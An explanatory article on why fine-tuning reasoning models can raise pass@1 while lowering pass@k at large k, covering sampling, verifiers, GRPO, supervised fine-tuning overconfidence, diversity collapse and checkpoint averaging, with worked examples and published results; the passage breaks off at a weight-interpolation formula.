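# Why pass@1 can hide regressions that pass@k at large k reveals in fine-tuned reasoning models

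## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure?

Pass@1 and pass@k score a language model on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, where k may be 10, 100 or several thousand. Both scores are common for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before giving an answer. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower kind of task, often raises pass@1 but sometimes also lowers pass@k at large k. When that happens, the model has stopped solving some problems it used to solve, even though its pass@1 has improved.

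### Sampling and checking

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A different draw early on can change the rest of the solution, so a hundred runs on the same problem will usually give many different solutions, some right and some wrong.

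Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples each token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token and all the samples come out the same. This does no harm when the model gets only one attempt, but if it gets a hundred, the other 99 add nothing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, found that the best temperature for one small version was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A success rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

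A verifier is the automatic check that marks a solution correct. In mathematics it is usually an answer key, which checks only the final answer. For code it is a set of unit tests, which run the candidate program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For formal mathematics it is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. Unit tests in particular are sometimes wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the tests from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. The tests rejected at least one of these solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

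### One problem, many attempts

Write p for the success probability, the chance that one sampled solution to a given problem is correct, for a fixed model and fixed sampling settings. Pass@1 is the average of p over a set of problems. For a single problem, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over the set.

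Suppose p = 0.05, so pass@1 is 5%. Ten attempts include at least one success about 40% of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.95^64, or a little under 0.04, so pass@64 is about 96%.

In real problem sets, p varies widely from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that the largest Codex model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so pass@1 averages about 36%. With 100 samples, the model is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third, which makes pass@100 about 80%. Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because putting the average of 36% into the formula as a single p would give practically 100%.

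Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they draw n samples for each problem, count the number c that the verifier accepts, and estimate pass@k from n and c, usually with an unbiased formula from Chen and colleagues. A closely related measure, coverage, is the share of problems solved at least once within a stated number of samples.

### From code to mathematics

Pass@k comes from program synthesis, where researchers had mostly scored a generated program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Textual resemblance is a poor guide to whether a program works. Chen and colleagues found that Codex programs that were certain to behave differently from the reference often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs that behaved identically. They took the alternative, judging programs by running test cases, from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues,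 2019), which translated pseudocode into programs. *SPoC* reported a success rate of 25.6% when it took only the top translation and 44.7% when it searched among alternatives with a budget of 100 compilations.

To evaluate Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

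The same idea appeared in mathematics within months. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and reported "test@N", the percentage of problems solved at least once in N guesses. Brown and colleagues later measured this with 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and formal proofs in Lean. Very weak models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% at least once with 10,000.

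### Picking one answer

Pass@k measures performance on the assumption that someone can recognise a correct sample among the k. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. Without the oracle, a system that draws many samples must still choose one answer, and the usual ways of choosing behave quite differently from pass@k.

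Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works when the correct answer is already the most frequent. If 30% of the samples for the earlier problem with p = 0.05 agree on one particular wrong number, the vote will return that number. Drawing more samples makes this more certain, while pass@k for the same problem approaches 100%.

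Best-of-N scores each of N samples and returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer, its success rate would equal pass@N, but the scorer is normally a trained model or a rough heuristic. Cobbe and colleagues trained a scorer, which they call a verifier although it is a fallible model rather than a fixed check, and found that accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates and then fell. They attribute the fall to larger searches being more likely to find wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler heuristic, keeping the sample with the highest average token log-probability. A version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample solved 44.5% with this heuristic and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to select the sample.

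The gap can become very wide. On MATH problems, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the voting or scoring method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Why anyone looks at large k

One practical reason is that, when answers can be checked at the time of use, pass@k forecasts how well a system will do if it samples k times and keeps whatever passes. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system resolved 43%. Repeated sampling also cost less in one comparison, where five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.62% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o resolved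 24.00% for $39. For this forecast, the relevant k is the number of attempts the operator will pay for. In ordinary mathematics, where no answer key exists at the time of use, the forecast doesn't hold, as the MATH figures show.

The other reason to use pass@k is to diagnose a low pass@1, which may mean that a model cannot solve a problem or that it can but seldom does. Many samples help to tell these apart. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) state that they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness. Any model that gives every token sequence a nonzero probability would eventually solve everything, so "can solve" has to mean "can solve within k samples". Yue and colleagues sometimes used k as high as 1,024 and reported that base models overtake their fine-tuned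 versions at large k, though studies disagree about this, as *Steepest Paths First* (2026) notes.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

The starting model in such a comparison is the model before the fine-tuning under study. If it has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, it is a base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the starting model on a set of problems, each with a solution written by a person or another model. Each update raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of these solutions. SFT does not use the model's own attempts. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and SFT runs often last several epochs.

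In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples solutions to a training problem, called rollouts. The verifier checks them, and the update makes accepted rollouts more probable and rejected ones less so. Many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, with a verification function. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, similarly distinguishes preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, from RLVR, which relies on a program. The best-known early success was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model with no SFT first, and average pass@1 on the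 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which many later RLVR experiments use. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares each rollout with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with each other. For each problem the model samples a group, 16 rollouts in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

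advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct rollout earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Because the advantage depends entirely on comparison with other attempts at the same prompt, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

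Distillation trains one model, the student, on solutions written by a stronger one, the teacher. Its simplest form is SFT on the teacher's solutions. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models this way, fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples for two to three epochs. The source of the solutions matters for coverage because a teacher's solutions may use methods that the student would practically never have sampled, while every rollout in RLVR comes from the model being trained.

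### What counts as a regression

Here, a regression, or lost problem, is one that the starting model solved at least once within a stated number of samples, such as 256, and the fine-tuned model did not solve at all within the same number. An average score can hide lost problems because gains on other problems can offset them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines coverage change as the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's. A value near zero may mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out.

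*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts lost and newly solved problems separately. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 6.3% of problems and newly solved 5.4%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 256 samples per problem. On the 2025 AIME, it lost 10% and gained none, but that is only three of 30 problems. A lost problem also need not have become impossible, because a model with a success probability of p = 0.005 per attempt will still fail all 256 attempts about 28% of the time. Some of the losses and gains in such counts are therefore due to chance.

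*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 377 questions. The base model solved 22 questions that the model trained on mathematics and code never answered correctly, and the trained model solved 12 that the base model did not. Coverage therefore fell by ten questions, or about 2.7 percentage points, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Because only 12 questions were newly solved, most of the rise in pass@1 must have come from questions that both models could solve.

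## How can pass@1 rise while pass@k falls?

On a single problem, pass@1 can't rise while pass@k falls. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@1 is p and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p makes k failures in a row less likely, so pass@k rises too. If p doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, pass@16 rises from 56% to 81%. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) prove as a lemma that pass@k for a single problem moves in the same direction at every k.

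If pass@1 rises over a set of problems while pass@k falls, then p, the probability that a single sample is correct, must therefore have risen on at least one problem and fallen on at least one other. Greater similarity among the tuned model's samples isn't enough to explain this, because pass@k goes up on a problem where they all converge on the right answer.

### Uneven success probabilities

Chen, Raventós and colleagues, who observed the pattern during supervised fine-tuning, illustrate the trade-off with two models and two problems. The first model always solves one problem and never solves the other, so its pass@k is 50% at every k. The second model solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@k is 1 − 0.9^k, which reaches 47% at six attempts, 52% at seven and nearly 100% at fifty.

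The general reason is that 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p for any k above 1. It climbs steeply near p = 0 and flattens as p approaches 1. If a model has p = 0.3 on each of two problems, its pass@10 is 97%. Moving 0.25 of success probability from one problem to the other gives 0.55 and 0.05, which leaves pass@1 at 30%. The first problem's pass@10 gains less than three points because it was already at 97%, while the second problem's drops to 40%, so the average falls to 70%. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so pass@k is highest for a given pass@1 when p is the same on every problem. Pushing two values of p further apart, with their sum fixed, always lowers pass@k.

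The slope of the function shows which problems matter at a given k:

slope of pass@k with respect to p = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) differentiates pass@k with respect to p, the chance that one sample succeeds, and gets k(1 − p)^(k−1). It notes that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. Making one sample more likely to succeed helps only in that case, and the factor k appears because all k samples improve together.

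At k = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so raising p by 0.01 adds the same amount to pass@1 on an easy problem as on a hard one. At k = 256 the slope is about 198 at p = 0.001, about 20 at p = 0.01 and only 0.0005 at p = 0.05. A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts on average is therefore already almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts. *RSPO* (2025), which develops a training method for pass@k, notes that with p = 0.5 and ten attempts, the chance of total failure is under one in a thousand, so raising p further is redundant. In a training loss that Chen, Raventós and colleagues built from pass@k, an example contributes a negligible gradient once p exceeds roughly 1/k. The benefit of raising p fades gradually, though. At p = 1/k, all k attempts still fail about 37% of the time, and the figure drops below 1% only at around 5/k.

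A small change to a model can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose an update raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.01 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 30.5%. Pass@100 stays at almost 100% on the first problem but drops from 87% to 63% on the second, so the average falls by nearly 12 points.

Training that raises pass@k can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers training that maximises pass@k directly, which weights each problem in the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of pass@k with respect to the problem's single-attempt success rate p. When k is large, nearly all the weight goes to problems with small p. If changes that help those problems hurt the others, and the others all have higher p, a small step that improves pass@k will lower pass@1.

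At very large k, only the problems with p close to zero still affect the score. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyzes this case for a continuous distribution of p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately c·p^(α−1), then the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the unsolved share, while with α = 0.5 it removes only about 29% of it. A smaller α means more problems have p near zero. If fine-tuning lowers α, the starting model will overtake the tuned one at some k, however large the tuned model's lead in pass@1.

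### A worked example

Take a set of 100 problems. The starting model has p = 0.5 on 20 of them, p = 0.05 on 60 and p = 0 on the remaining 20. After fine-tuning, the model has p = 0.9 on 40 problems, p = 0.05 on 20 and p = 0 on 40. The two curves are

starting model: pass@k = 0.2(1 − 0.5^k) + 0.6(1 − 0.95^k)

tuned model: pass@k = 0.4(1 − 0.1^k) + 0.2(1 − 0.95^k)

At k = 1, the starting model scores 0.10 + 0.03, or 13%, and the tuned model scores 0.36 + 0.01, or 37%. As k grows, each model's score approaches the share of problems on which its p is above zero, 80% for the starting model and 60% for the tuned one.

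| k | Starting model | Tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 37.0% | +24.0 |
| 4 | 29.9% | 43.7% | +13.8 |
| 16 | 53.6% | 51.2% | −2.4 |
| 64 | 77.7% | 59.2% | −18.5 |
| 256 | 80.0% | 60.0% | −20.0 |

The starting model overtakes the tuned model at k = 14, where it leads by 50.7% to 50.2% after trailing by 49.2% to 49.7% at k = 13. By then both models solve nearly all of their easier problems, of which the tuned model has 20 more. The starting model has 40 more problems at p = 0.05, so it moves ahead once it solves more than half of those 40 on average, which happens when 0.95^k drops below one half.

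The starting model has p = 0 on 20 problems, 0.05 on 60 and 0.5 on 20. The tuned model has p = 0 on 40 problems, 0.05 on 20 and 0.9 on 40. Pass@1 rises mainly because of the 40 problems at 0.9. Pass@256 is nearly the same for problems at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, so it falls because the number of problems at zero doubles.

The uneven success rates across problems greatly lower pass@16 for both models. If p were the same on every problem, the starting model's pass@16 would be 89% instead of 53.6% (at p = 0.13), and the tuned model's would be 99.9% instead of 51.2% (at p = 0.37).

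In a real model, the zeros would usually be very small probabilities. If 20 of the tuned model's 40 zeros were p = 0.001 instead, its pass@256 would be about 64.5%, far below the starting model's 80%. By 10,000 attempts, both models would be at 80%.

### Histograms from real models

Yue and colleagues plotted such a histogram for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, before and after reinforcement learning. Training increased the number of problems with success rates near 1.0 and reduced the number at low rates such as 0.1 and 0.2. It also increased the number with a measured rate of exactly zero, meaning that no sample succeeded. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the crossovers that Yue and colleagues reported to polarisation, in which training pushes some success probabilities towards 1 and lowers others.

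Supervised fine-tuning can do the same. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 100 samples per GSM8K test problem from successive checkpoints of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. As training went on, the average error rate fell, while more problems had error rates near 0 or 1. They suggest that the model comes to oversample one guess on each problem, which makes p very high where the guess is right and very low where it is wrong. They also reproduced the effect in a linear classifier trained to distinguish two overlapping clouds of points. Once the classifier separated its training examples, further training made it more confident. Its success probabilities on 400 test points moved towards 0 and 1, and pass@k fell while pass@1 kept rising.

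Dang and colleagues summarise the trade in an inequality involving the mean and variance of p across problems:

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − mean)² + variance]^(k/2)

At k = 2 the two sides are equal, and for larger k the right-hand side is a ceiling that rises with the mean and falls with the variance. They take the growing variance to explain why pass@k dropped. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because the ceiling can be far above the actual score. In the 100-problem example, fine-tuning raises the variance from 0.035 to 0.188, but it also raises the mean enough that the ceiling on pass@16 rises from 85% to 99%, while pass@16 itself falls from 53.6% to 51.2%.

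When two models have the same pass@1, the number of problems with a success probability near zero is a better guide to pass@k at large k than the variance of those probabilities. For example, a model with p = 0.85 on half the problems and 0.05 on the other half has a much larger variance than one with p = 0.5 on 90% of them and zero on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 45%, but at k = 256 the first solves practically all the problems and the second only 90%. Some evaluations therefore report the distribution of success probabilities more directly, using measures such as Cover@τ, the share of problems whose success probability is at least τ.

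### Losses that the curves conceal

The histogram fully determines the pass@k curve, but it doesn't show which problems are in each bar. In the 100-problem example, fine-tuning may have raised all 20 problems at 0.5 and 20 of the 60 at 0.05 to 0.9, dropped another 20 of the 60 to zero, and left the rest unchanged. The tuned model would then have lost 20 problems and gained none. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have raised the 20 problems at 0.5 and the 20 that the starting model could never solve to 0.9, while dropping 40 of the 60 to zero. The histograms and curves would be identical in both cases, although the second involves twice as many lost problems. Pass@256 falls by 20 points either way, because the change reflects only losses minus gains.

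Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared solved problems one by one and found cases in which gains and losses cancelled out. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 256 samples per problem, before and after supervised fine-tuning. Both versions solved 19 problems (63.3% coverage), but the tuned model had gained four and lost four. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After 150 steps, its pass@256 on Minerva was still 62.5%, with nine problems gained and nine lost.

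A model's score can also rise even though it no longer solves some problems it solved before. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on Minerva rose from 63.2% to 66.9%, a net gain of ten problems. The tuned model solved 28 problems that the original model had not, but failed on 18 that the original had solved.

Yue and colleagues list the solved problems for two comparisons. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards. All 19 were among the original 23, so the drop of four equals the number of problems lost. On a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the total fell from 23 to 20, but the tuned model had lost four problems and gained one, so the drop of three understates the losses.

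Chance accounts for some of this turnover, as Wu and colleagues warn. In two runs of the same model, with 256 samples per problem in each, a problem with p = 0.0027 would have a one-in-four chance of counting as lost and the same chance of counting as gained. A few such problems could produce much of a result like four lost and four gained on the AIME. Only a per-problem comparison can find losses that the totals hide, but confirming that p has fallen on any of those problems takes more samples.

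### When the curves never cross

A tuned model can lose the ability to solve some problems even if it stays ahead at every k. In the 100-problem example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the success rate to 0.9 on the 20 problems that started at 0.5 and the 20 that started at zero. It leaves 50 of the 60 problems at 0.05 unchanged and drops the other ten to zero, so the tuned model can no longer solve them. It still leads the starting model at every k, with pass@1 rising from 13% to 38.5% and the limit at large k rising from 80% to 90%.

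*AuXSpec* (2026) contains a real but much milder case. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs in Lean, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, the model after reinforcement learning had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. Both models solved 256 problems, neither solved ten, the later model alone solved 33, and the starting model alone solved one. The pass@k curves don't show that one loss, which could easily be chance.

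Sometimes the per-problem check finds no losses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with one version trained with GRPO and another with MaxRL, using 4,096 samples per problem on the 2025 AIME. The MaxRL model solved every problem that either of the other two solved, plus three that neither solved.

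## How does pass@k show that supervised fine-tuning went too far?

A fine-tuned model may beat its starting model at every k and still be worse than it was earlier in training. To check for this, evaluators save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and measure pass@1 and pass@k on each. For a given k, training went too far if it continued past the checkpoint with the highest pass@k. The best checkpoint for one attempt is often not the best for a hundred, so training can go too far for pass@100 while pass@1 is still improving.

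Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021, when they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K for 100 epochs. The share of test problems it solved with a single guess rose almost throughout, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. The two curves come from different sampling settings, temperature 0 for the single guess and 0.7 for the hundred, but each was the best setting they found for its purpose. They attributed the fall to repeated training on the same solutions, which makes a model overconfident, so that its samples cover fewer of the possible solutions. They needed varied right and wrong solutions to train their scorer, so they generated them with a model trained for only two epochs.

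Test loss soon began to rise in the same run, which was another warning sign. The model was assigning lower probability to the reference solutions of unseen problems, even though its single-guess accuracy kept improving.

### Four epochs on MATH

Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured the decline at much larger k. They fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on another 500. In their main experiment, each training example consisted of a problem and its final answer, so the model learned to answer without writing out any reasoning. The last column is for about 4,000 samples per problem.

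| Training completed | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over the four epochs, pass@1 rose by three points and pass@4K fell by 19.5. Pass@1 was highest after the fourth epoch, pass@16 after the second, and pass@k for the two larger values of k after the first. Pass@4K may have peaked before the first epoch ended. These figures don't show how any checkpoint compares with Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, so they are evidence that fine-tuning went too far, but not that the starting model overtakes the fine-tuned one as k grows.

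The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 behaved similarly. Its pass@4K fell from 84.2% to 65.9%, while its pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 8.2% over three epochs and then slipped to 7.9% in the fourth, so the fourth epoch made the model worse by both measures.

Chen and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter checkpoints on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where pass@4K dropped from 80.5% after one epoch to 35.8% after four. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers uniformly at random would solve about 98% of the problems within 4,000 attempts. The first checkpoint had a pass@1 of only 0.2% and was probably doing little more than guessing, so the later drop in pass@4K mainly shows that the guesses became less varied. Guessing correctly is harder on MATH, where many answers are fractions or algebraic expressions, but less varied guessing may also explain some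 of the decline there.

### Overconfidence

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reference solution. This loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so training continues to raise the probability of answers that the model already gives most of the time. This does no harm on the training problems, where the reference answer is correct, but the model learns to assign equally high probabilities to its answers on new problems, and those answers are often wrong.

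To measure this, Chen and colleagues generated a greedy answer to each test problem by choosing the model's most likely token at every step, then calculated the probability of the model sampling that whole answer. These probabilities rose steadily over the four epochs. By the end, only a small portion of the answers with very high probability were correct. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, about 99 of every 100 samples will repeat it.

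How much confidence is too much depends on k. Suppose that on some set of problems the model's first choice of answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If it samples its first choice with probability q and its second with probability 1 − q, then

pass@k = 1 − 0.6(1 − q)^k − 0.4q^k

With one attempt, the best value of q is 1, which gives 60%. With two attempts it is 0.6, which gives 76%, and with ten it is about 0.51, which gives 99.9%. A model that kept q at 1 would stay at 60% however many samples it drew. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best level of confidence for longer lists of candidate answers, assuming that answers the model ranks higher are at least as likely to be correct as those it ranks lower. Both bounds fall as k increases.

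They also looked at which training examples cause the harm. At 11% and 86% of the way through the first epoch, they calculated how one more training step on problems of each difficulty level would affect a test loss based on pass@256. Problems of every level helped at the earlier point, but by the later one the second-easiest level had stopped helping and the easiest did harm. The model had not seen any of these problems before, so easy examples can cause overconfidence even when they are new, and repetition, which Cobbe and colleagues blamed, can't be the whole explanation.

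If overconfidence lowers pass@k, then limiting it should raise pass@k again. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing cross-entropy with

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^k)

where p is the probability of the reference answer. This is the pass@k-based loss mentioned earlier, which hardly raises p any further once it is well above 1/k. After four epochs with k set to 256, the model was far less confident in its greedy answers than the one that had trained on cross-entropy. Across several versions of the loss, each model did best when the number of test samples was close to the k in its training loss. Models that trained for a large k beat the cross-entropy model at large k and lost to it at small k. Because the experiment changed confidence directly, it is better evidence for the explanation than the fact that confidence rose while pass@k fell.

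The gain was smaller on formal proofs, where a proof checker rejects lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write Lean proofs one step at a time and gave it about 4,000 attempts at each theorem in the MiniF2F benchmark. It proved 37.4% of the theorems after ordinary training and 39.5% with the best setting of a step-by-step version of the new loss. Five models trained with different settings, including the ordinarily trained model, together proved 43.6%. The ordinarily trained model proved 39.5% when given the same total number of attempts, so most of the pooled gain came from the differences between the models.

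### When the model writes out its reasoning

Reasoning models normally work through a problem before answering, so the experiment with worked solutions is closer to practice. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the full solutions in MATH and measured pass@k up to k = 64. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.0% after three and 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7%, then fell to 60.9%. That 0.8-point drop is about as large as its standard error and may be chance, but the ten-point gain before it is clearly real. On this evidence, three epochs were much better than one for both scores, and two more epochs made little difference.

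The smaller k may explain part of the contrast with the first experiment, but not all of it. When the model answered directly, even pass@16 fell from 31.4% to 22.9% between the second and fourth epochs. With written reasoning, pass@16 was almost flat, at 41.6% after three epochs and 40.9% after five. The probability of the model's most common final answer also rose only slightly with further training, which fits the overconfidence account. Limiting confidence with a version of the new loss for k = 64 still made a difference. After five epochs, pass@64 was 64.3% instead of 60.9%, but pass@1 was 7.8% instead of 9.9%.

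Written reasoning doesn't fully prevent the decline. Cobbe and colleagues' GPT-3 model wrote out its solutions, and so did the two small models that Dang and colleagues studied, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Dang and colleagues trained their models for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased GSM8K or MATH problems. Pass@1 continued to improve with longer training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They calculated pass@k by putting each observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which tends to underestimate it, but with 100 samples per problem this bias can explain little of the peaks at k = 4.

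### Diversity collapse

On the GSM8K test problems, Dang and colleagues measured how varied Gemma's 100 samples were in three ways:

- Answer diversity is the number of different final answers divided by the number of samples.
- Operation diversity is the same ratio for sequences of arithmetic operations, so two solutions that reach the same answer through different calculations count as different.
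- Semantic diversity compares the solutions as texts. A separate model turns each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure is based on the average similarity between these lists.

All three kinds of diversity declined during training. The decline in operation diversity shows that the model was converging on one line of reasoning for each problem, as well as one answer. This convergence lowers pass@k only on problems where the model converges on a wrong answer.

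At the last checkpoint of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, eight ordinary samples included the correct answer on 73.7% of problems. If a system could instead list the model's eight most probable distinct answers, the figure would be 87.8%. So on many of the problems the model failed in eight samples, the correct answer was among its eight most probable answers, but the samples repeated other answers instead.

Dang and colleagues call the average error rate the bias and the spread of success probabilities across problems the variance. In these terms, fine-tuning lowered the bias but raised the variance. Sampling from the last Gemma checkpoint at a temperature of 1.5 made its solutions more diverse and lowered the variance, but it also produced more mistakes, which raised the bias again. Stopping fine-tuning early also leaves the bias higher, because it gives up the later gains in pass@1.

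The effect was weaker in a larger model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, which contains mathematics, science and coding questions with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose at a constant rate. Pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly after the early epochs but did not fall, even though the share of distinct answers did. With only 40 samples for each of the 30 problems, the test could not have revealed a loss that appears only at several hundred attempts. The results do show that answers can become less diverse without lowering pass@k while the model is still learning to solve more problems.

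### Averaging two checkpoints

Early checkpoints tend to have the better pass@k and late ones the better pass@1. Weight interpolation combines the two without any further training. A checkpoint is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters, and two checkpoints from the same run have the same list with different values. Interpolation takes a weighted average at each position:

new parameter = δ × early parameter + (1 − δ) × late parameter

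If a parameter is 0.20 in the early checkpoint and 0.30 in the late one, then δ = 0.5 gives 0.25. After doing this for every parameter, the evaluator loads the interpolated parameters as an ordinary model and samples from it. Running this model takes no more compute than running either original, whereas averaging the outputs of the two models would require running both.

The method, WiSE-FT, originally averaged a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version to keep accuracy high on data unlike the training set. Dang and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch of fine-tuning. With δ = 0.5, the averaged model's pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising as later checkpoints were averaged in, even though those checkpoints' own pass@k was falling. On GSM8K, no temperature between 0.7 and 1.6 raised an unaveraged Gemma checkpoint's pass@k to that of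 the final averaged model. Averaging reduced both the error rate and its spread across problems, while a higher temperature improved one at the expense of the other.

Averaging also helped when majority voting or a scoring model had to pick one answer from Gemma's samples on MATH, where the averaged model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint. In the 7-billion-parameter run, pass@k's growth had slowed but pass@k had not fallen. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, so averaging can help even when the curves show no overshoot.

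### Finding overshoot between the base model and the final one

Interpolation can also help to diagnose overshoot. Instead of fixing the weights of the average, an evaluator moves in steps from one model to the other and tests each point on the way. If some point in between does better than the final model, the fine-tuning changed the parameters more than it needed to. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, did this with the base model at one end:

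W(α) = W₀ + α(W* − W₀)

Here W₀ are the base model's parameters and W* are the final model's. α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the final model, and α = 0.5 gives a model whose parameters are halfway between the two.

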